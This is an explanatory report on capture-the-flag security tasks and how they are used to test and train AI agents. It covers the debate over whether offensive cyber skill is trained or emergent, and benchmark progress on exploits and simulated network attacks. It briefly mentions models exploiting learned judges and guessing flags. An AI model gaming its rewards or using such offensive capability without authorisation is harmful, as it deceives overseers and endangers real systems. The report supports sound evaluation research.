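# Capture-the-flag security tasks in AI training, and whether offensive cyber skill is trained or emergent

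## What is a capture-the-flag task, and why does it suit both testing and training?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security exercise in which the solver has to recover a secret string, called the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable target. A program checks whether the string is right. Hackers and teachers developed such tasks for competitions and courses. Since 2023 researchers have also given them to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to measure how well they can attack computer systems. Some researchers now train models on them too. When a new model hacks better than the last one, this double use makes it harder to tell whether its developer taught it to hack or the skill came from general gains in coding, reasoning and long autonomous work.

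### The competitions

The name comes from the outdoor game. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, traces the best-known contest, at the DEF CON hacking conference, back to 1996. It describes two main formats. In an attack-defence contest, teams compete to seize and hold target machines. In the more common Jeopardy format, organisers publish stand-alone puzzles, and each flag earns points. Language-model researchers started with the Jeopardy puzzles.

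Most of these puzzles fall into a few categories. Cryptography puzzles give the solver an encrypted message or a flawed encryption scheme to break. Web puzzles put the flag behind a website with a security hole. Reverse engineering puzzles give the solver a finished program, usually without its source code, to figure out what it does. Binary exploitation puzzles (players call them "pwn") typically involve a program running on a remote server, which the solver must make malfunction so that it outputs the flag. Forensics puzzles hide the flag in data such as a disk image, a corrupted file, or a recording of network traffic. These categories overlap. CTFd's *CTF Challenge Categories*, a guide from the makers of a popular competition platform, notes that exploitation puzzles often call for reverse engineering as well.

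Flags usually follow a published pattern, such as the competition's name followed by text in curly brackets. Players therefore know when they have found one, and organisers need no judges. The text may be random characters or a phrase, often a joke about the puzzle. Janse van Rensburg and Baker point out that players who have half of a phrase can sometimes guess the rest, which a random string prevents.

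A flag counts as evidence of a solution because the solver can't simply open it. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili (2024) describe in *DOJO* how their teaching platform at Arizona State University stores the flag in a file that only the challenge program has permission to read. A student who submits the flag has normally found a way to make that program reveal it.

### A toy task, from prompt to check

Suppose the task description reads: "Someone moved every letter of this message the same number of places along the alphabet. Recover the flag, which has the form toy{...}." The attached text file contains one line, wrb{juhhq_dssoh}.

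One way to solve the task is to use the flag's known pattern. The flag must start with t, but the text in the file starts with w, which is three places after t, so every letter needs to move back three. A solver who missed this could write a few lines of code to print all 25 possible shifts. Moving back one place gives gibberish, vqa{itggp_crrng}, while moving back three gives toy{green_apple}.

The solver submits that string. The checking program compares it with the correct flag and returns 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. A misspelled flag such as toy{green_appel} scores 0, and so would a faultless explanation of letter-shift ciphers with no flag at the end. The program doesn't check how the solver got the flag, so a lucky guess scores 1. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this weakness in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*

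Real tasks begin and end in much the same way. The difficulty is all in the middle, which may take an expert hours.

### Agents, harnesses and the first benchmark

A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt a CTF task, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, runs its commands on a computer, returns the output, and repeats. A model acting through tools is called an agent. The full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, commands and their outputs, is called a trajectory. Harnesses can be very simple. The one in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) has two basic functions, one to run a command and one to submit a flag.

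The choice of harness still affects the score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the success rate of the best-performing harness for one of its tests. A CTF score therefore measures a model and harness together, and comparing models run in different harnesses can mislead.

Interactive CTF testing of language models began with InterCode-CTF, which Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues introduced in the 2023 workshop paper *Language Agents as Hackers*. They took 100 tasks from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's competition for high school students, and rebuilt them in a command-line environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Each task had an instruction, the necessary files and a hidden flag. The agent received a reward of 1 if it submitted the correct flag within ten turns and 0 if it ran out of turns.

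GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, solved 40 of the 100 tasks. It did best on general skills (20 of 33) and poorly on cryptography (4 of 19), and it solved none of the four binary exploitation tasks. GPT-3.5 and two open models could not reliably issue well-formed commands. These results are now outdated. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports 95% on a slightly trimmed version of the same benchmark, and Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in an elite human contest, where it beat 93% of the field.

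When GPT-4 found a flag, it did so within a few turns. If its first idea didn't work, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model had some security knowledge, probably from its training text, but could not turn it into a series of actions. This is thin evidence, from one model and 100 school-level puzzles, but it suggests that some of the skills GPT-4 lacked, such as persistence and changing course, are useful in any long task, not just in security.

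### Finding a weakness and using it

"Offensive cyber skill" covers at least two abilities. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into an attack that makes the software do something it should not. A person or a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) list the two separately when they compare security environments in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*.

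A single flag often requires both, and the final score of 1 or 0 does not separate them. The trajectories are more informative. Milner and colleagues labelled the steps agents took in more than 1,400 CTF attempts, and found that 52% went on gathering information, 19% on analysing vulnerabilities and 15% on exploitation.

A cyber range is more demanding than a typical CTF puzzle. It is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many steps to reach a final objective, such as moving from one machine to the next until it controls a particular server. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili describe ranges as closer to real conditions than the more game-like CTFs, since they often use known weaknesses in actual software. Mistakes also matter more in a range because there are more steps to complete. If a range had ten steps and an agent completed each one 90% of the time, with no retries, it would finish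 only about 35% of runs.

### Counting success over several attempts

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 0.9^12, or about 28%, chance of failing 12 times in a row, and so about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Because the same model can score 10% or 72% depending on the number of attempts, a score reported without k means very little.

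The formula does not apply to a benchmark average. If a model always solves one of a benchmark's ten tasks and never solves the other nine, its pass@1 and pass@12 are both 10%, because extra attempts help only on tasks the model solves some of the time.

In practice nobody knows p, and plugging in the observed success rate gives results that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) offers the usual correction. Run n attempts, count the c that succeed, and work out what fraction of all possible draws of k attempts would include a success:

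pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts succeed, so pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 94%.

CTF tasks suit this kind of counting unusually well because checking the flag shows which of the twelve attempts succeeded. With an essay or a medical answer, someone still has to work out which attempt was the good one.

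### Where a flag enters training

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completing the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

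In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to answer questions and follow instructions by imitating examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score may come from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences, or from an automatic check of the result. When the check is automatic, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes the two scoring methods as a learned judge and a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

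CTF material has a role in pretraining, though flag checks do not. Players publish their solutions as "writeups", and Zhuo and colleagues collected 8,361 of them from public sources. Pretraining on much of the web probably includes some of these writeups, whether or not the model's developer had security in mind.

In supervised fine-tuning, the flag can be used to filter training examples. Zhuo and colleagues had existing models attempt 658 CTF challenges, kept only the trajectories that ended in a captured flag, and trained other models to imitate them. This let them select good examples without reading thousands of command logs.

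In reinforcement learning, the flag check can supply the reward, which is 1 if the agent submits the right string and 0 if it doesn't. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained a small model this way in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. They chose cryptography puzzles partly because solutions can be checked precisely.

Both uses depend on the check being fast and objective. Reinforcement learning takes far more attempts than experts could grade by hand, whereas comparing two strings takes almost no time or compute. A learned judge is fast too, but it makes errors, and a model in training can drift towards outputs that exploit them. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for rewarding verified outcomes instead. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that where every task has a clear programmatic check, there is no need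 for a separate reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

An exact check can still reward the wrong thing, of course. It guarantees only that the agent produced the string.

### When almost every attempt fails

A flag is limited as a training signal because it comes only at the end of an attempt, or not at all. An agent that makes excellent progress for 35 of its 40 commands but never finds the flag can score the same 0 as an agent that did nothing useful. Even when an agent succeeds, the flag doesn't show which commands mattered. *VeriGate* (2026) calls this a lack of step-level credit assignment.

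Hard tasks pose a worse problem, which is clear in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method and the one Muzsai and colleagues chose. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If one attempt in eight captures the flag, the average is 0.125, the success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. Training then pushes the model towards what it did in the successful attempt. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

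Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures:

s = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For hard tasks the p^G term is negligible, and what remains is the pass@k formula again. With groups of eight, the numbers fall off quickly:

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of eight that teach the model something |
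|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

Ordinary tasks have this problem too. In one training run on short Python exercises, *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) found that 83% of attempts earned no reward. That figure counts single attempts, so the share of groups with no success was presumably lower. Using flags to filter training examples has the same problem. The models that Zhuo and colleagues used captured flags on only 274 of their 658 challenges, and the other 384 challenges contributed no examples.

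As Xia and colleagues observe, when a model cannot solve a problem at all, standard reinforcement learning has no correct attempt to learn from. Researchers have ways around this, such as sampling more attempts, starting with easier tasks or adding hints. A flag reward can make a rare success common, but the first successes have to come from abilities the model already has.

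## What would it mean for the skill to be trained, or to be emergent?

Researchers often call the abilities behind a model's first captured flags "emergent". The word commonly means either that a skill appeared suddenly as models grew larger or that it appeared although no training task targeted it. Either can be true without the other, so people arguing about AI and hacking are wrong to take a sudden jump in skill as proof that nobody trained for it.

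### Sudden or untargeted

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the first meaning its standard form. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph, scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then climb steeply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

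The second meaning is about how the skill arose. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) uses emergence to mean that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Its example is GPT-3's ability to take on a new task from a description in the prompt, which GPT-3's developers had neither trained for nor expected. This report calls such a skill a by-product and, from here on, uses "emergent" in this second sense unless otherwise stated.

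Krakauer and colleagues found both uses in the literature and find neither satisfactory. They would reserve "emergent" for cases where a network has formed new, simpler internal representations that explain its performance. Benchmark scores can't show that, so this stricter definition doesn't help much in deciding where hacking skill comes from.

A skill can appear suddenly even when models are trained on it directly. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models on school maths problems. The weakest models still scored near chance, and scores rose sharply only past a threshold. A skill can also develop gradually as a by-product, for example if hacking scores rise a little with each release while the developer works on something else.

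### Does strict scoring create the jump?

Many sudden jumps in measured ability may come from how researchers score answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer has L tokens (words or pieces of words) and a model gets each one right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, the model scores about p^L. As models grow, p may rise steadily while p^L stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

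They tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. The familiar jump appeared when they counted exact answers, but performance improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in those same answers. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. Beyond arithmetic, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice.

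A flag check is an exact match, so CTF scores are open to this objection. What compounds in a security task, though, is mostly the chain of steps before the flag. Take a task with 32 steps, and assume that each step succeeds independently at the same rate and that a run ends at its first failure:

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Runs that complete all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.08% |
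| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 99% | 27 | 73% |

Someone who runs ten attempts and counts only full successes would probably see none from the first model, about two from the second and seven from the third. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the average number of steps was rising all along.

Something similar happened when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. Its improvement can be described as six more steps on average or as a new ability, depending on the measure.

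The formula fits these results only loosely. An average of 16 steps corresponds to a per-step success rate of about 95%, at which roughly two runs in ten should finish, but Opus 4.6 finished none. This could be bad luck, since all ten runs would fail about 9% of the time. Or a few steps may be much harder than the rest and stop most runs.

Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that models did much worse in phases of a simulated attack where they had little training data, such as reverse engineering. Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, then asked them to keep a running total over many turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task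 went on, and fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The planted errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. An agent whose command fails can also often try another, so the simple formula underestimates its chance of success.

Still, the formula shows why success on long tasks depends so heavily on the reliability of each step. Under the same assumptions, Sinha and colleagues show that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 138 at 99.5%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete, whether the improvement came from security training or from general practice at carrying out multi-step tasks.

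### Replies to the scoring objection

One reply accepts the arithmetic but questions giving partial credit. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that a model which answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Snell and colleagues add that in many settings that matter for policy, the outcome of interest is all-or-nothing. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps has not taken over the network. On this view, the jump in full successes is worth reporting even if it results from gradual improvement.

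Other researchers reply that some jumps are real. Snell and colleagues found a sudden rise on two question-answering benchmarks even with a smooth score, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Berti and colleagues describe a similar result from three models of up to 32 billion parameters.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment with many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that did well and a group that did poorly. With only one model per size, improvement could therefore look sudden or smooth depending on which group each model fell into. Developers rarely train a frontier model more than once, so a single surprising release is weak evidence about the trend.

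Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages, without denying that emergent abilities exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as contested whether such abilities appear suddenly. The objection that apparent jumps come from the scoring method seems strong for hacking, because success often depends on dozens of steps in a row. The jumps that remained under smoother scoring came mostly from knowledge and reasoning tests with short answers.

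This debate is about the shape of the curve. Hacking scores could rise smoothly because security training grew steadily, or jump because the model became slightly more reliable in general. To tell whether the skill was trained or is a by-product, we need to know what the model was trained on.

### From reading about attacks to practising them

A model's least direct exposure to offensive security is through pretraining text, which probably includes security manuals, vulnerability reports and CTF writeups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says large training datasets make AI systems particularly capable at finding vulnerabilities in publicly available code. Developers can remove some of this material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded exploit collections, malware source code and practical attack know-how. Such a filter still leaves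 a great deal of ordinary code, including code with bugs.

Next, general coding and agent training gives a model practice in reading unfamiliar programs, running commands and changing course when something fails, even if it never mentions attacks. GPT-4 was poor at changing course in the 2023 picoCTF test.

Training a model to find or patch flaws is closer to offence, though its purpose is usually defensive. To repair a flaw, the model has to work out what an attacker could do with it. CTF tasks train the model to attack, but the targets are puzzles built to be broken. Training on exploit development is the closest to offence, because it rewards the model for turning a flaw into a working attack.

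According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), models with security-specific pretraining, at one end of this range, were mature and widely available early in 2026, while agents trained in security environments, at the other end, were underexplored. This judgement is about the whole field, and any one company's private training could be quite different.

Most models probably get several of these kinds of exposure, in very different amounts. If a model's training included a dozen CTF tasks among a million coding exercises, saying it was "trained on CTF tasks" would be true but misleading.

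### Hard cases

Suppose a developer rewards a model only for finding flaws in software, and the model later writes working exploits. The developer trained vulnerability discovery, and exploit development was a by-product because no task required it. How surprising this is depends on how the tasks verified a flaw. If a flaw counted only when the model made the program crash, the model had already practised the first part of writing an exploit.

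Being able to find vulnerabilities doesn't automatically make a model able to exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never exploited them unaided. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a rerun of the experiment. So if a model trained only to find vulnerabilities started writing exploits, something else must have improved as well, perhaps its ability to complete long engineering tasks.

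The developer's intentions can also complicate the distinction. A developer might teach a model to code using thousands of real bug fixes, some of which happen to close security holes. The model would then practise security work even though nobody meant to teach it. The definition used here goes by what the tasks reward, so this model has had some training in patching, though someone who goes by the developer's purpose would call the same skill a by-product.

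The word "explicitly" can hide this difference. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its cyber capabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary, turns this into a claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. The original wording doesn't establish this much stronger claim.

A model might also solve a puzzle by remembering a solution it read during pretraining. That success counts as a by-product because no training task targeted the skill, but the model only recalled the answer. Another model might train on single CTF puzzles and then compromise a whole network, which requires chaining techniques it was trained to use only individually. "Trained" and "by-product" therefore describe particular skills, and one model can have many of each kind.

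### What each view predicts

People who credit security training and people who credit general progress should expect different results from the same tests:

| Test | If the skill is mostly trained | If it is mostly a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Add security tasks | Cyber scores rise far more than they would after the same amount of other training | A capable model improves only a little |
| Leave security tasks out | Cyber scores fall behind those of models that code equally well | Cyber scores keep up |
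| Compare cyber gains with general gains | Cyber scores jump when developers add security training, even if other scores barely move | Cyber scores rise along with coding, reasoning and long-task scores |

None of these tests gives a clear answer. Adding security tasks may mainly teach a model to use the harness properly, which would raise its score without making it better at hacking. Leaving them out does not remove what the model learned in pretraining. Beam's cyber results were in line with those of comparable open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), but this gives the by-product view little support unless we know how much security training the other models had.

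Parallel trends in cyber and software skill are also ambiguous. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The figure for software tasks, based on data from the research organisation METR, was 4.2 months. General progress could explain both trends, but so could companies expanding their coding and security training at about the same pace.

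Experiments in other fields suggest that the answer may vary from one security skill to another. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on one field at a time, with 3,000 problems from each of six fields. Maths, coding and science scores rose even when the training came from another field. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved substantially only when models trained on that kind of problem. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which covers maths, coding and science much more heavily. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models reached about 30% on a puzzle test after training on puzzles, while training on other fields helped little or not at all.

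Neither study included hacking, and the explanation from pretraining is a plausible interpretation of the results rather than something directly tested. If it also holds for hacking, general training should improve the well-documented parts of security, such as spotting common flaws in public code, but work with little documentation, such as reverse engineering, would need separate practice.

### Why both views can be partly true

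General training and security training can also build on each other. A model learns almost nothing from a flag reward until some of its attempts succeed. Better general skills could produce those first successes, and training on security tasks could then make them common.

Snell and colleagues' results also support this. They fine-tuned snapshots of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and found that training on a task shifted the point at which performance takes off towards weaker models. More training examples shifted it further. The tasks were maths and general knowledge, but the lesson transfers easily to cyber skill. Direct training may teach a weaker model a skill that a stronger model would pick up as a by-product. A skill could therefore be trained into one generation of models even if it would have appeared without direct training in the next.

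This makes it hard to divide the credit between security training and general skills, because each one's share depends on which is added first. Suppose a weak model solves 1% of a set of security tasks before security training and 2% after, while a stronger general model solves 10% before and 60% after. If the weak model gets security training first, that adds 1 point, and better general skills then add 58. If general skills improve first, they add 9 points, and security training then adds 50.

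## How fast has the skill grown on public benchmarks?

Working out where models' hacking skill came from requires knowing how much they have and when they gained it. This is hard to measure because no test stays difficult for long. Since 2023, researchers have moved from school puzzles to real software flaws to simulated company networks, and models have caught up each time. In November 2026, models beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network the first time anyone used it as a test. No single test covers the whole period, so growth has to be estimated from several tests that overlap only a little.

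### Puzzle sets that ran out

By the end of 2024, agents could solve nearly all of the 100 high school puzzles in InterCode-CTF. NYU CTF Bench, which researchers at New York University released that year, was much harder. Its 200 puzzles come from CSAW, a student competition the university runs, and in 2025 the university's own agents solved only about a fifth of them.

Models saturated Cybench in less than two years. *Cybench* (Zhang et al., 2024) collects 40 CTF tasks from four competitions and scores an agent by the share of tasks in which it captures the flag. When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints. Anthropic later ran 35 of the tasks (its infrastructure couldn't handle the rest) and reported pass@1 averaged over many trials. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026,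 scored 100% over 30 trials of each task. Claude Mythos Preview also scored 100% in April 2026. Harnesses and budgets changed over this period, so the models themselves don't account for all of the rise.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview score equally on Cybench, but in Anthropic's Firefox experiment Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Cybench is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes one model from the next. A saturated benchmark still shows that a skill is present, but anyone who relied on Cybench alone would have concluded that the skill did not grow between February and April 2026. The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many tests into one cyber index.

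OpenAI grades its models on a set of professional-level CTF tasks and reports pass@12, the probability that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, which it estimates from 16 attempts at each task. This score can be much higher than the model's success rate on a single attempt. A task that the model solves in only one of its 16 attempts scores 75%, because that is the chance that a random draw of 12 attempts includes the success. Two successes score 95%, and five or more score 100%, since any draw of 12 must then include a success. A model that solved every task in 5 of 16 attempts would have a pass@1 of 31% and a pass@12 of 100%.

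OpenAI reported that scores on its CTF tests rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for long coding jobs, that November. On this kind of score, most of this increase could come from tasks that went from never solved to occasionally solved.

AISI sorts its own suite of 95 CTF-style tasks into four tiers, for technical non-experts, apprentices, practitioners and experts. It reports each model's average success rate in each tier. In the top two tiers, models get five runs at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per run. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

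The gentic.news article *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos* gives a lower figure for the same model, with Mythos Preview at 68.6% on expert tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. Whether GPT-5.5 is ahead depends on which Mythos Preview figure is used. All the scores in that comparison would fit a tier of 21 tasks with five runs each. If that guess is right, the two models differ by three runs out of 105, too few to rank one above the other. The next models are GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%, and those gaps are too large to dismiss.

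### Real flaws in place of puzzles

Whoever writes a puzzle plants the weakness and makes sure a solution exists. Some newer benchmarks instead use flaws that people found in real software and have since fixed.

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each based on a known software flaw. The model gets the old code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The grader runs that input on the old and repaired versions, and counts a success if only the old one fails. Reproducing a known flaw this way is easier than finding a new one and well short of exploiting it. When researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released the benchmark in June 2025, the best agent solved about 12% of the tasks. A year later, Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version of GPT-5.5 for authorised security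 work, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 81.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5. With three models within four points of each other, CyberGym is close to saturation, even though the best of them still fails about a seventh of the tasks.

Two benchmarks from spring 2026 test exploit development. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an input that triggers a flaw proves only that the flaw is real and reachable, which is not enough for an attacker.

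ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. A program checks for 16 separate capabilities rather than a single flag. These fall into five tiers, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes inside V8. This is close to the partial credit that critics of all-or-nothing scoring ask for.

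Even so, the May 2026 results show a sharp gap at the top. Every model that Cheng and colleagues report on could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress on the tiers above that. In the shared harness, only Mythos Preview reached the top tier, on 21 of the 41 flaws. (A flaw counts if any of six trials succeeded, three with each of two versions of the prompts.) One other model reached the top tier on two flaws, using its developer's private harness. Partial credit shows the weaker models improving on the lower tiers, as one would expect if the skill builds up gradually, but it doesn't remove the gap at the top.

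Within four months, a model had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that score for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The previous model had scored 78.5%, according to Goryachev. The benchmark has more than one summary score, so these percentages may not be on the same scale as 21 out of 41.

Because GPT-6 Astra might have seen material about the older flaws in training, OpenAI then built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. The model scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score could also be lower because the newer flaws are harder, and the two scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the new test leaves more room to measure improvement. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on these flaws too, while generating much less text.

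ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws from many open-source projects, V8, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. The model receives the flawed code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and a live target. It must gain unauthorized access on the target and read a newly generated flag. A second model checks that the attempt used the intended flaw. In the standard setting, each attempt has a two-hour limit and several of the software's protections are turned off.

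| Model | Score reported | ExploitGym tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | 1.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 25.95% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | 39.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 42.4% |

The two Claude figures correspond to 15 and 157 tasks solved through the intended flaw, by models released two months apart. If every captured flag counts, Mythos Preview's total rises from 157 to 226, or 25% of the tasks, which is about the same as GPT-5.5's score. Developers also run their models in the harness they recommend for them. Small differences between companies in this table therefore mean little, but a rise from under 2% to over 40% is far too large for scoring rules or harnesses to explain.

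GPT-6 Astra's results on these two benchmarks differ enough that either one alone would give the wrong idea of how fast the skill was growing in September 2026. On ExploitBench, it improved on its predecessor by more than 20 points and finished the test. On ExploitGym, it beat GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model from three months earlier, by only three points.

### Operations with many stages

Exploiting one flaw is usually only part of an attack. CyScenarioBench, from the testing company Irregular, tests whether a model can complete a long scenario from start to finish, including making a plan and recovering when a stage goes wrong. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. The benchmark would therefore look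 almost solved on a pass@k score with a large k, although the average success rate still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Irregular has a harder suite too. FrontierCyber sets 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted weakness and no guarantee that the developers of the test know a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them and GPT-6 Astra 86. Irregular predicted the difficulty of each challenge in advance:

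| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Human experts' advance judgments of difficulty are evidently a poor predictor of model performance, except on the hardest challenges, none of which either model solved. This affects any measure of progress that ranks tasks by their difficulty for humans.

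Improvement has also been uneven across skills. On Irregular's set of 22 short tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate rose from 94% to 100% in network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion (avoiding detection). Any account of where hacking skill comes from has to explain why evasion barely improved while the other two skills reached 100% on these tasks.

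### Simulated company networks

AISI's cyber ranges test these skills in combination. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Cooling Tower, a range that covers industrial control systems, was still unsolved then. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network that comes before the industrial part, so the range didn't test its ability to attack industrial equipment.

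Later in the spring, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

The rise from three completions to six in ten attempts could be luck. If two models both had a true success rate of 45% on a range, their results over ten runs each would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make real improvement more likely, and AISI concludes that skill can jump between versions of one model, without any new release.

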